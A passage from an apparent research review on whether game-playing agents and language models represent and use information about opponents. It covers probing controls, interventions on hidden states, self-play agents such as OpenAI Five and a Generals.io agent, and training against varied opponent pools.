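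Part of that 74.7% comes from uneven labels. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe that answers "empty" every time is right at least half the time. The simplest safeguard is to report the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In one test on the language model BERT, a probe identified names of people, places and organizations with 93.5% accuracy, but this baseline would have scored 86.1%. Another safeguard is to balance the classes before training the probe.

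A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. Probes with extra layers can represent complicated functions, and with enough training data they can learn almost any task from a hidden state that preserves the input. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

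| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have memorized most of its answers. This is the main reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe memorized a lot too.

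The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but argues that the control task used to measure selectivity is hardly comparable to the real task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorization.

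Later researchers have therefore designed controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, so they had detected more than position.

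For a game-playing agent, the equivalent control is to give each opponent in the training pool a random label. If a probe predicts those labels as well as it predicts the opponents' real types, it has learned to recognize individual opponents and may not have detected any information in the hidden state about how they play.

A probe may pass all these tests and still read out information that the network never uses. Baselines can't rule this out, because they don't change the network's behavior.

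### Changing the hidden state

Researchers change hidden states in three main ways. As an example, take a hidden state of only two numbers, $h = (5, 0)$, and suppose a probe for "frequent bluffer" has the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The probe's score is $w \cdot h = 3$, and a score above zero indicates a frequent bluffer.

- *Erasing* removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$. The new state is $h - (w \cdot h)\,w = (3.2, -2.4)$, and its score is 0, so the probe can no longer tell the types apart.
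- *Shifting*, often called steering, adds a multiple of $w$. Subtracting $6w$ gives $(1.4, -4.8)$, with a score of −3, as if the opponent were a rare bluffer.
- *Patching* replaces $h$, or part of it, with the hidden state from another run, such as a hand with the same cards against a rare bluffer.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical information BERT relies on by erasing it. Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe often finds the same information in another. So they repeatedly trained a probe and erased its directions until new probes did no better than always guessing the same answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As controls, they erased an equal number of random directions and, separately, gave the erased information back to the network to see whether its performance recovered.

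A probe recovered words' parts of speech from the network with 92% accuracy. Erasing that information cut the network's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while a random erasure cut it only to 90%. Another probe recovered where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much the network depended on the property.

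Their method of erasing removed too much, however. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object. The original method removed 779 directions and reduced word-prediction accuracy to 9%, but removing 779 random directions reduced it to 5%, so the result was uninformative. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which erases one direction per class, from the average hidden state of the other classes to the average of that class. This removed only 41 directions and reduced accuracy to 79%, compared with 94% after removing 41 random directions. Giving the relations back to the network restored its performance. The network therefore does use grammatical relations, which the original method couldn't have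 shown.

If erasing a fact does more damage than random erasure, the network relied on that fact or on something closely correlated with it. If erasing it does no damage, the network didn't need the fact at that layer in a form that a linear probe can detect. It may have used the fact earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries, or it may hold a second copy that the probes missed.

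Shifting tests a more specific prediction, that an agent pushed toward "frequent bluffer" should call more often with medium-strength hands, not merely play differently. Large shifts can damage any network's performance, so the natural control is a shift of the same size in a random direction. Patching avoids some of this risk because the network itself produced the inserted values in another run. If behavior changes to fit that other run, the patched part carries information that distinguishes the two runs and affects what the network does. Researchers often search for the small part of the hidden state that has the greatest effect when exchanged, but this search can find a part that changes behavior when patched and plays no role in ordinary operation.

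An intervention can reveal opponent modeling only in situations where the value of knowing the other agent is above zero. If one action is best against every type, as with the opponents who bluff 40% and 60% of the time, even an accurate shift from one type to another should not change a perfect player's action.

### Networks that only predict game records

Karvonen's chess networks learned to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. They received no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. The larger network still made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting (roughly 1300 Elo) of the chess engine Stockfish.

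The networks also tracked the players' skill. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating, and its average error was 150 points. This was weak evidence, since most players in the data are rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. He therefore tested whether a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network.

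Then he changed the estimate. He averaged the hidden state over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". The table shows the larger network's win rate against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
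| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses are weak evidence that the network uses its skill estimate, since almost any disturbance makes a network play worse. Karvonen did make sure that the altered networks still chose legal moves over 98% of the time. The gain after random openings is much harder to explain as damage. Random moves look like beginners' play, so a network trained to continue the game predicts more bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. When Karvonen raised the estimate, the network continued the game as a better player would.

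The network forms this estimate of a player's strategy type and uses it for imitation, without any incentive to beat that player.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which information goes unused. They examined Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves and receives the players' ratings as an input. They chose more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and almost equally accurate at every rating. Maia-2 represents the threat at low ratings too, but predicts a move that ignores it.

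Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which converts the hidden state into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The hidden state therefore contained enough information to find the best move, though the retrained layer is itself a kind of probe and could have learned to combine that information in new ways. In a less invasive test, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features related to the relevant concept. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

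Poker adds hidden information. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a network based on GPT-2, an early language model, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. It learned to fill in missing pieces of the written record. They then probed it for several facts:

- *Hand rank*, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe reached about 80% accuracy and a nonlinear one about 98%, after they had limited the number of examples of common hands.
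- *The action a player took*, with the action itself hidden from the network. Both kinds of probe reached about 80%.
- *Equity*, the chance of winning the hand, with all the private cards except one player's hidden. A nonlinear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the values from simulations, so they account for about a third of the variation.

Hand rank can be computed from cards that appear in the record. It was easiest to decode from the earliest layers, where the hidden state is still close to the input, and the nonlinear probe did far better than the linear one. Both results would be expected if the probe itself computes the rank from the cards. Kamel and colleagues report no result for an untrained network, which would have tested this explanation. Equity is closer to a belief about hidden information, but a player can estimate it from her own cards and the shared ones without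 considering her opponents' bets.

The experiment did not pair these probes with an intervention, although an appendix discusses editing the hidden state as part of the approach. The probes also did not target any opponent's cards or style. Style would have been hard to detect because the simulator gave every player a new one at the start of each hand. The experiment shows that parts of the game can be decoded from the network, but not that the network uses them or models the players.

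Kamel and colleagues do explain why a pure predictor might model players. Let $z$ be a fact that the record doesn't state, such as a player's cards or style. The probability of the next event $x$ after a history $H$ is

$$p(x \mid H) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, H)\, p(z \mid H)$$

The last factor is a belief about the hidden fact, and a network that predicts perfectly has to take it into account in some form. Take the two opponents from the earlier poker example, whose bets are bluffs 60% and 10% of the time. If the player is equally likely to be either one, the chance that the next bet is a bluff is 35%. Now suppose the record shows that the player's last two bets were bluffs. The frequent bluffer does this 36% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time, so the player is the frequent bluffer with probability 36/37, and the chance of another bluff rises to about 59%. A network that only predicts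 the record will predict more accurately if it makes this inference, even though it isn't playing for chips.

Training on prediction alone can therefore give a network decodable information about other players, and in Karvonen's case the network also uses that information. Finding the opponent's type with a probe inside a competitive agent doesn't show that competition produced that information. Testing this requires comparing the agent with a network trained to predict the same games, with no reward for winning.

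### How language models track beliefs

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and much of that text is about people with mistaken beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B, a small language model, with stories about such beliefs. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. One set of probes predicted whether a statement about the milk was true, and another predicted whether Noor believed it. They applied the probes to each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. The probes could predict the truth from many heads, but they could predict Noor's belief from only a small group in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy.

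When asked what the character believes, the model answered only 33% of the false-belief stories correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. It mostly answered with what was actually true instead of what the character believed. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the model's hidden state toward "the character believes this, and it is false". This raised accuracy on these stories to 66% but lowered it from 95% to 85% on stories with true beliefs. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. The original shift also improved predictions of what the character would do next, from 30% to 40% on false-belief stories.

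Shifting shows that a direction matters, but not how the model arrives at the belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in larger models by patching. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. A second story uses new drinks, and its right answer is tea, which it mentions first. They copied the hidden state at the last word from the second story into the first:

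1. When they copied it from late layers, the answer became tea. Those layers already hold the drink itself.
2. When they copied it from middle layers, the answer became beer, which is wrong for both stories. Those layers hold a pointer to the first-mentioned drink, and the model then looked up that position in the original story.

Prakash and colleagues call the model's method a lookback. The model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, stores the labels with each drink, and uses them to find the right drink when it is asked the question. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback to retrieve what the other character did. The procedure resembles looking up an entry in a table, and its basic step is not specific to reasoning about minds.

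Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked how models keep a belief apart from the truth. Their stories state both, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the word for the color, one small part of the hidden state stores the value, and changing it affects answers about reality about as strongly as answers about belief. Later, at the question, another part selects which of the two colors to report. When they copied this second part from a story about a different object in a different color, the answer always switched to the other color in the original story, never to the color from the story they copied from. In one model, OLMo-2, erasing this part during ordinary operation cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while random erasure did almost nothing. The erasure result also shows that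 the model normally uses this part, which copying alone could not establish.

Their experiments include a case of information that can be read out of the network but is not used. At the word for the color, a linear probe distinguishes "believed" from "real" perfectly, and its controls stay near chance. Yet the part of the hidden state that controls the answer at that position does not distinguish them. A researcher using only the probe would have located the separation at the wrong word.

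Language models can learn to separate general knowledge from beliefs attributed to a person without competing against other agents. *Mechanist* (2026), in which an AI research system studied other models, identifies attention heads that make this separation. As Pythia-1B, a small open model, trained on ordinary text prediction, this ability changed in step with the effect of disabling the heads. But the test stories state who saw what, and the model only has to report what a person believes. In a game, an agent has to infer its opponent's beliefs from the opponent's actions and then choose a response.

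Sobotka and colleagues studied whether three open language models use the information about an opponent that can be read out of their hidden states. They did not train the models for the games. In the simplest game, a model and a fixed opponent choose between two actions for several rounds. The researchers could read the opponent's habits more accurately from the model's hidden state than from its stated estimate. When they shifted the hidden state toward a different kind of opponent, the model's choices moved closer to those it made against a real opponent of that kind in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In their poker game, shifting the internal estimate of the opponent's card in one of the models did no better than chance.

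They also calculated that in about 95% of the simple games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have scored higher than the model's own play. That estimate was of how often the opponent chose each action, the one fact that their input baseline predicted nearly as well as the probe did. The models therefore ignored useful information, but it may have been little more than the record of past rounds, so the result doesn't show that they had worked out their opponents and failed to act on it.

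In the test by Xie and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.4 was weaker at inferring the opponent's belief than at acting on it. When Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's estimates to their models' prompts, the models changed their choices a lot but didn't consistently earn more.

### The order of evidence

Evidence that an agent models its opponents comes in four grades, each of which requires the ones before it.

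| Grade | What a researcher has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe recovers the fact from games it wasn't trained on | Hand rank in Kamel and colleagues' poker network |
| Decodable beyond controls | The probe beats constant guessing, the same probe on the raw input or an untrained network, and random labels | Opponent type in Sobotka and colleagues' models, which beat the raw input |
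| Used | Erasing, shifting or patching the fact changes behavior as predicted, and random changes do not | The belief direction in Zhu and colleagues' model |
| Used for opponents never met | The same intervention works against opponents from outside the training pool | Weak effects in Sobotka and colleagues' simple games, where each opponent's habits were new |

The last grade matters most for agents trained against a limited pool of opponents. An agent that has met ten scripted poker players can learn to recognize which one it faces and repeat the reply that worked before. A probe would find the opponent's bluffing rate in its hidden state, because each script has its own rate, and patching hidden states between scripts would change its play. Against an eleventh player with a new bluffing rate, this agent can only use its reply to the script that looks most similar, while an agent that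 estimates the rate itself can still find the right reply. A researcher can tell the two agents apart by training the probe on the ten scripts, applying it unchanged to the eleventh player, and checking whether shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction still changes the agent's calls and folds in the way the new bluffing rate requires.

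## What agents trained by competitive self-play know about their opponents

Researchers have decoded information from inside several agents that learned to win by playing against copies of themselves. Nearly all of it concerns the state of the game world, such as where a flag is, or the agent's own plans, such as which tower it is about to attack. Very little concerns the opponent's goals, beliefs or strategy.

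### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and restart from their own base. Each agent sees only its own view of the game, as a human player would.

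Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once and drew each agent's teammates and opponents from that group, so the training was not pure self-play. After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than strong human players. An agent that played only copies of itself and was rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

To find out what the successful agents had learned, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. For each fact, they trained a linear probe on the agent's hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on held-out games. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a moment when the fact is true above a moment when it is false, so guessing scores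 50%.

The probe for "both flags are away from their bases" scored 91%. The same probe scored 70% on an agent trained only against copies of itself, with the game's standard points as its reward. The gap can't be attributed to the varied opponents, because the two agents also differed in their rewards and memory design. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained network as a baseline, but they did not edit the hidden state to test whether the agent's play depended on these facts.

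Some facts were represented by a single unit of the network. For example, one unit was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. During training, the agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and their teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues discuss questions about where things are and who is holding what, but none about what an opponent intends or believes.

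### OpenAI Five's memory

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 40 minutes to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five, which learned by playing current and past versions of itself, beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, examined whether the system's memory contains plans. Each hero has its own recurrent network. Training adjusted these networks over stretches of only 16 steps, about two seconds of play, so the researchers expected the memory to carry any longer plan.

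They trained small networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from this memory. The label for an event is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event is about to happen at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks with each step further back. At about 7.5 steps per second, an event one minute away has a label of about 0.61, and an event that never comes has a label of 0. The training data came in slices of 34 seconds. For events beyond the end of a slice, the decoder's own prediction at that point served as the label.

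The decoders predicted where a hero would go, which buildings its team and the enemy would destroy, and whether the hero was about to kill or die. Raiman and colleagues tested them on 1,000 self-play games with memories from different stages of training. Predictions of the team's own objectives stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last one, version 56,000. The researchers found evidence of objectives 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. In the second game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

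An agent may be able to predict which building the enemy will attack without knowing the enemy's plan, since a group of enemies near a weakly defended tower will probably attack it. The decoders had several layers, so they could have worked this out themselves from a memory that records only positions. The researchers could not rule that out because they compared only versions of the agent, with no baseline decoder trained directly on the agent's inputs. Because the opponent was a copy of the agent, the agent could also have predicted its target using the same computation that selects its own.

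The decoders did not teach the agent this information. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main report on the project, states that only the decoder predicting who will win sent a training signal back into the agent, and that signal had a very small weight. The other decoders learned without changing the agent.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earn 1 point at each step when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 when a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Nobody rewarded the agents for using objects, but they went through six strategies:

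1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the forts.
4. Ten million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the forts, which the physics of the simulation allowed.
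6. Hiders locked every box before building.

This is an arms race, as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis would predict, but the skill that improved was tool use. To measure what else the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks. They compared the agents' performance with that of untrained networks and of agents trained on curiosity, a reward for reaching rarely visited situations.

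In one task, the agent watches six boxes slide behind walls and has to report how many went to each side. The researchers froze the agent and trained only a classifier on its hidden state, in effect a probe. On this task, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curious ones. They did slightly better than both comparison groups at three other tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, finding the right order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked spots. In the fifth task, building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than an untrained network, even though hiders routinely build shelters. Baker and colleagues attribute the mixed results to skills that are entangled and hard to reuse.

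All five tasks concern objects, places and memory. None tests, for example, whether a hider keeps track of which boxes a seeker has seen. The winning strategies give little reason to expect that hiders do, because a fort that blocks every line of sight works against any seeker, whatever it knows or wants.

### Newer agents and hidden information

More recent work has looked for information that the opponent is hiding. *IRumAI* (2026) describes an agent that learned Indian rummy, a card game with hands of 13 cards, by reinforcement learning. A linear probe on its hidden state predicted the opponent's hand in 6,000 games against three other programs. The 13 cards that the probe ranked highest included 47.2% of the opponent's cards. Card counting, which only rules out cards the agent can see elsewhere, found 37.3%. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because both players see any card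 picked up from the open pile and card counting ignores these pickups. A stricter baseline would include them, and anything the probe added beyond it would be inference from the opponent's choices.

The best evidence comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Players see only the cells next to their own territory, so they have to search for the general, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used the simplest form of self-play, in which the agent always played against its current version and was rewarded only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during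 a two-month trial. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community considers the best human ever.

Straka and colleagues gave the agent much of what a player would otherwise have to remember about the opponent. Its input includes the opponent's land and troop totals over the last 512 turns, from which it can infer whether the opponent is expanding or gathering an army. For each cell, the input also includes the last enemy army seen there and how long ago it was seen. A probe that recovered the opponent's troop total from this agent would only be recovering something the agent was given as input.

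The agent has to infer the enemy general's position, however. The researchers examined the network's 56 attention heads, which control how information flows between parts of the board. Most had no clear function, but one seemed to follow the enemy general. They divided the board into 64 patches and, over 2,048 self-play games, compared the patch this head weighted most with the general's true position.

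| Stage of the game | Head points to the right patch | Within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the players meet | 3% | 23% |
| After they meet, general not yet seen | 32% | 79% |
| After the agent has seen the general | 94% | 99% |
| Random guessing | 1.6% | 12% |

Random guessing is easy to beat because the rules place the two generals at least 17 steps apart, and the place where the armies first meet narrows the possible locations further. A short calculation from these facts might locate the enemy general as well as the head does. Straka and colleagues also note that they have not shown that the agent's choices depend on the head. It feeds the part of the network that estimates who is winning, and its influence on moves could be small. Researchers could test this influence by changing the head's prediction to a wrong patch and watching where the agent sends its troops.

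In one game, the head shifted its weight away from the nearest candidate positions as turns passed without an attack. Straka and colleagues suggest this is because an opponent who started nearby could already have attacked. If so, the agent treats the opponent's inaction as evidence about hidden information.

Programs can also represent such beliefs explicitly. Ataraxos, for example, uses a separate belief network that Sokota and colleagues trained for it. Explicit beliefs do not guarantee strong play, however. Human.exe, a rule-based Generals.io program, calculates where the enemy general might be, but it lost all 13 of its rated games against the self-play agent. In *InfoChess* (2026), a chess variant with a hidden enemy king, scripted players scored higher when they used a learned belief about the king's position, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning beat them all.

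The table sorts the decoded facts by what they describe.

| Agent | Decoded fact | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Both flags are away from their bases | Game world |
| Capture the flag | The teammate is carrying the flag | Game world |
| Capture the flag | The agent will soon be in the opponent's base | Own plan |
| OpenAI Five | Which enemy building the team will destroy | Own plan |
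| OpenAI Five | Which of its own buildings the enemy will destroy | Game world, possibly the opponent's plan |
| Hide-and-seek | How many boxes are behind each wall | Game world |
| Indian rummy | The opponent's cards | Game world, hidden by the opponent |
| Generals.io | The position of the enemy general | Game world, hidden by the opponent |

### Why self-play gives little reason to learn who the opponent is

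Self-play rewards the pattern in the table. In pure self-play, an agent's only opponent at any time is its own current version. The opponent can therefore have only one strategy type, and the agent gains nothing by identifying it.

In the earlier poker example, suppose the agent's copy is the frequent bluffer. Calling wins chips, so training makes the agent call more often until it always does. The agent never has to work out whom it faces, because its weights already contain the right response. If the copy then turns into the rare bluffer, calling loses chips, and further training turns the calls into folds. The agent has adapted to its opponent, but only through changes to its weights over many games, and it can no longer adapt this way when training ends. It would have to find out during play which type it was facing only if it met both at random.

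Cards, flags and generals are in new places in every game, so the weights can't store their locations and the agent has to infer them as it plays. Plans can also vary between games. If the agent sometimes attacks on the left and sometimes on the right, so does its copy, and predicting which attack is coming helps the agent win. Self-play therefore gave OpenAI Five an incentive to anticipate the enemy's next target but much less to learn what kind of player the enemy was, though playing past versions of itself gave it some variety in opponents.

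Straka and colleagues found a hint that an agent's weights retain information about the habits of recent opponents. They compared the newest weights with an average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From round 4,000 on, the averaged version was stronger by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. They suggest that the average may preserve responses to opponents that the newest version no longer plays against, or that averaging may smooth out abrupt changes, which would have nothing to do with opponents.

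Agents with fixed habits are vulnerable to opponents who study them. Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional game testers play as a team against a fixed pair of capture-the-flag agents on one complicated map. After six hours the testers won consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their moves to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games. The testers had built a model of their opponents, and the agents could not change their weights in response.

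### Adding a model of the other agent

Researchers can also learn what a plain agent is missing by adding a module that models the other agent and measuring the gain. If the module helps, the plain agent probably had not learned what the module provides or could not use it. The comparison is fair only if the module adds nothing else useful, such as memory or steadier learning, which accounted for part of the gain in Petran and Edelkamp's food race.

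Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a module that works by simulation. The agent's network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess about the other player's goal, and outputs a move. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and checks whether it predicts the move that player just made. It then adjusts the guessed goal to make that move more likely, ten times per turn in most experiments. The researchers tried it in three games in which the players can't see each other's goals:

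- *Coins* is cooperative. Each player gets one of three colors as a goal. The shared reward is the square of the number of coins collected in one player's color, plus the same for the other player's color, minus the square of the number in the third color. A pair that collects four coins in each of its colors earns 32, and a pair that also picks up the four useless coins earns 16.
- *Recipes* is competitive. Each player needs certain items to complete a recipe, and there are only enough for one of them.
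- *Doors* is cooperative. One player has to stand on a switch to open the door that the other needs to go through, so it must work out which door that is.

In the competitive game, agents with the module won about 75–80% of games against agents without it and against two kinds of agent that learned to predict the other player's next move. In the coin game, they clearly earned more than all three other kinds of agent. They had a smaller lead in the door game, partly because they took longer to infer the other player's goal. Across the three games, they identified that goal and kept the right answer until the end in about 60–80% of episodes.

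The plain agents did not learn to infer the goal, even though they had recurrent memory and an incentive to do so. In the coin game, the agents that predicted their partner's next move were correct about half the time, but they could not use these predictions to choose coins better. They picked up no more coins in the partner's color than in the useless one. The designers gave the module a list of possible goals, which an agent in a new game would not have.

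The module helped under both cooperation and competition, but the sizes of the gains can't be compared because the scores measure different things. The cooperative scores are shared rewards or success rates, while the competitive score is a head-to-head win rate. The games also differ in their goals, layouts and lengths.

An agent can learn to model another agent without trying to win a game. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) rewarded a learner for causing changes in its own internal summary of a scripted agent. In one task, the learner could remove a piece of wall and watch the other agent take a new path. The learner's predictions were more accurate in unfamiliar settings than those of a learner that only watched. The researchers then used the learned model to improve play in collaborative and competitive tasks.

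What the module should predict depends on the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compares three existing methods with an agent that has no opponent model. LIAM predicts the opponent's next action and what the opponent currently sees, MeLIBA predicts only the opponent's actions, and OMG predicts a future state of the game. The paper also introduces MIX, which separately predicts the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each prediction.

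In Kuhn's three-card poker, MIX and LIAM did best. This makes sense because a hand lasts only two or three moves, and what the opponent sees includes its hidden card. In a chase game where the agent sees only nearby pursuers, OMG sometimes did worse than an agent with no opponent model, though it matched MIX in some versions of a food-gathering game where everything is visible. MIX also did best in a football game with six opponents. Each of MIX's four predictions, tested alone, performed poorly in at least one game.

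The agent without an opponent model had no memory, so part of MIX's gain could come from memory alone. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues checked this with a single recurrent network trained on all four predictions. In a version of the chase game where the agent could see every pursuer, MIX still outperformed the memoryless agent, but the recurrent network did not. Memory and extra training signals therefore don't explain all of MIX's advantage.

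The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from MIX's internal summary. The probe was far more accurate than chance, and more accurate than a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The information came from MIX's prediction modules, which the researchers trained on the opponents' true actions and observations. The reward for winning adjusted only how the agent weighted and used the modules' outputs.

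In poker, these opponents were scripts that differed in how often they bluffed with the jack and called with the queen. In the chase and food games, they were agents that the researchers had trained beforehand. None of them was a copy of the learner. The researchers could also vary how much the opponents differed from one another in the chase and food games, and the gaps between the methods generally grew as the opponents became more different.

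## Training against many different opponents

In self-play, an agent can store the right reply to its opponent in its weights. Researchers can remove this shortcut by drawing each training opponent at random from a varied pool and not telling the agent which one it faces.

### Why a varied pool makes inference pay

Matching pennies is a simple example of how much an agent can gain by identifying its opponent's type. The agent wins a round if it picks the same side of the coin as its opponent. Half the opponents in the pool play heads with probability 0.7, and the other half with probability 0.3. Heads comes up half the time across the pool, so any fixed strategy wins 50% of rounds. An agent that knew each opponent's type could win 70%.

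By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds that the opponent favors heads by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{h-t}$$

With three more heads than tails, the odds are about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. An agent that now plays heads wins 67% of the time, because 0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67.

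An agent that isn't told its opponent's type does best by copying whichever side the opponent has played more often. It wins 58% of the time on average after seeing one round, 63% after five and 66% after nine. Over 100 rounds it wins about 69, while an agent that knows the type from the start wins 70 and one that draws no inference wins 50.

This incentive disappears if the agent gets a label for each opponent, because it can then learn one reply per label and ignore the history. Varied opponents also don't create the incentive if one action is best against every type, because the agent then gains nothing from knowing which type it faces.

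The agent in this example needs to remember only one number, the count of the opponent's heads minus its tails. This number summarizes the opponent's habits but does not represent its beliefs or desires.

Xie and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded games of hide-and-seek to forecast the opponent's next move, with a description of the opponent's type and settings in the prompt. When they removed the description, the mean squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then continued training two copies of the model, one always with the description and one without it in half the examples. On new games with no description, the second copy's error was about a third lower (0.034 against 0.049). It improved against opponents that reason at depths 1 and 2 but got worse against those at depth 0. Its forecasts against depth-2 opponents were still not clearly better than always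 guessing one half.

### A network trained on 310 opponents

Ostrow, Yang and Seo, in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, studied the internal representations of an agent that had learned from reward alone. They programmed 503 opponents in eight classes to play matching pennies, and trained the agent, a recurrent network, against the 310 opponents in three of those classes.

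| Class | How it chooses | In training | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias detector | Exploits statistical biases in the agent's recent choices | Yes | 50% |
| Linear combination | Turns a weighted sum of recent choices and outcomes into a probability | Yes | Above 50% |
| Pattern | Repeats a fixed sequence of up to six choices | Yes | 100% |
| Second bias detector | Also uses the outcomes of those choices | No | 50% |
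| Mimic | Copies the agent's choice from one to five rounds earlier | No | 100% |
| Bandit | Favors one side, and redraws the odds every 50 to 75 rounds | No | Depends on the odds |
| Two kinds of Q-learner | Learn from reward which side pays | No | Above 50% |

The network had 128 memory units. Each round it received only its own previous choice and whether that choice had won, which is enough to work out what the opponent played. The opponent changed every 150 rounds without notice.

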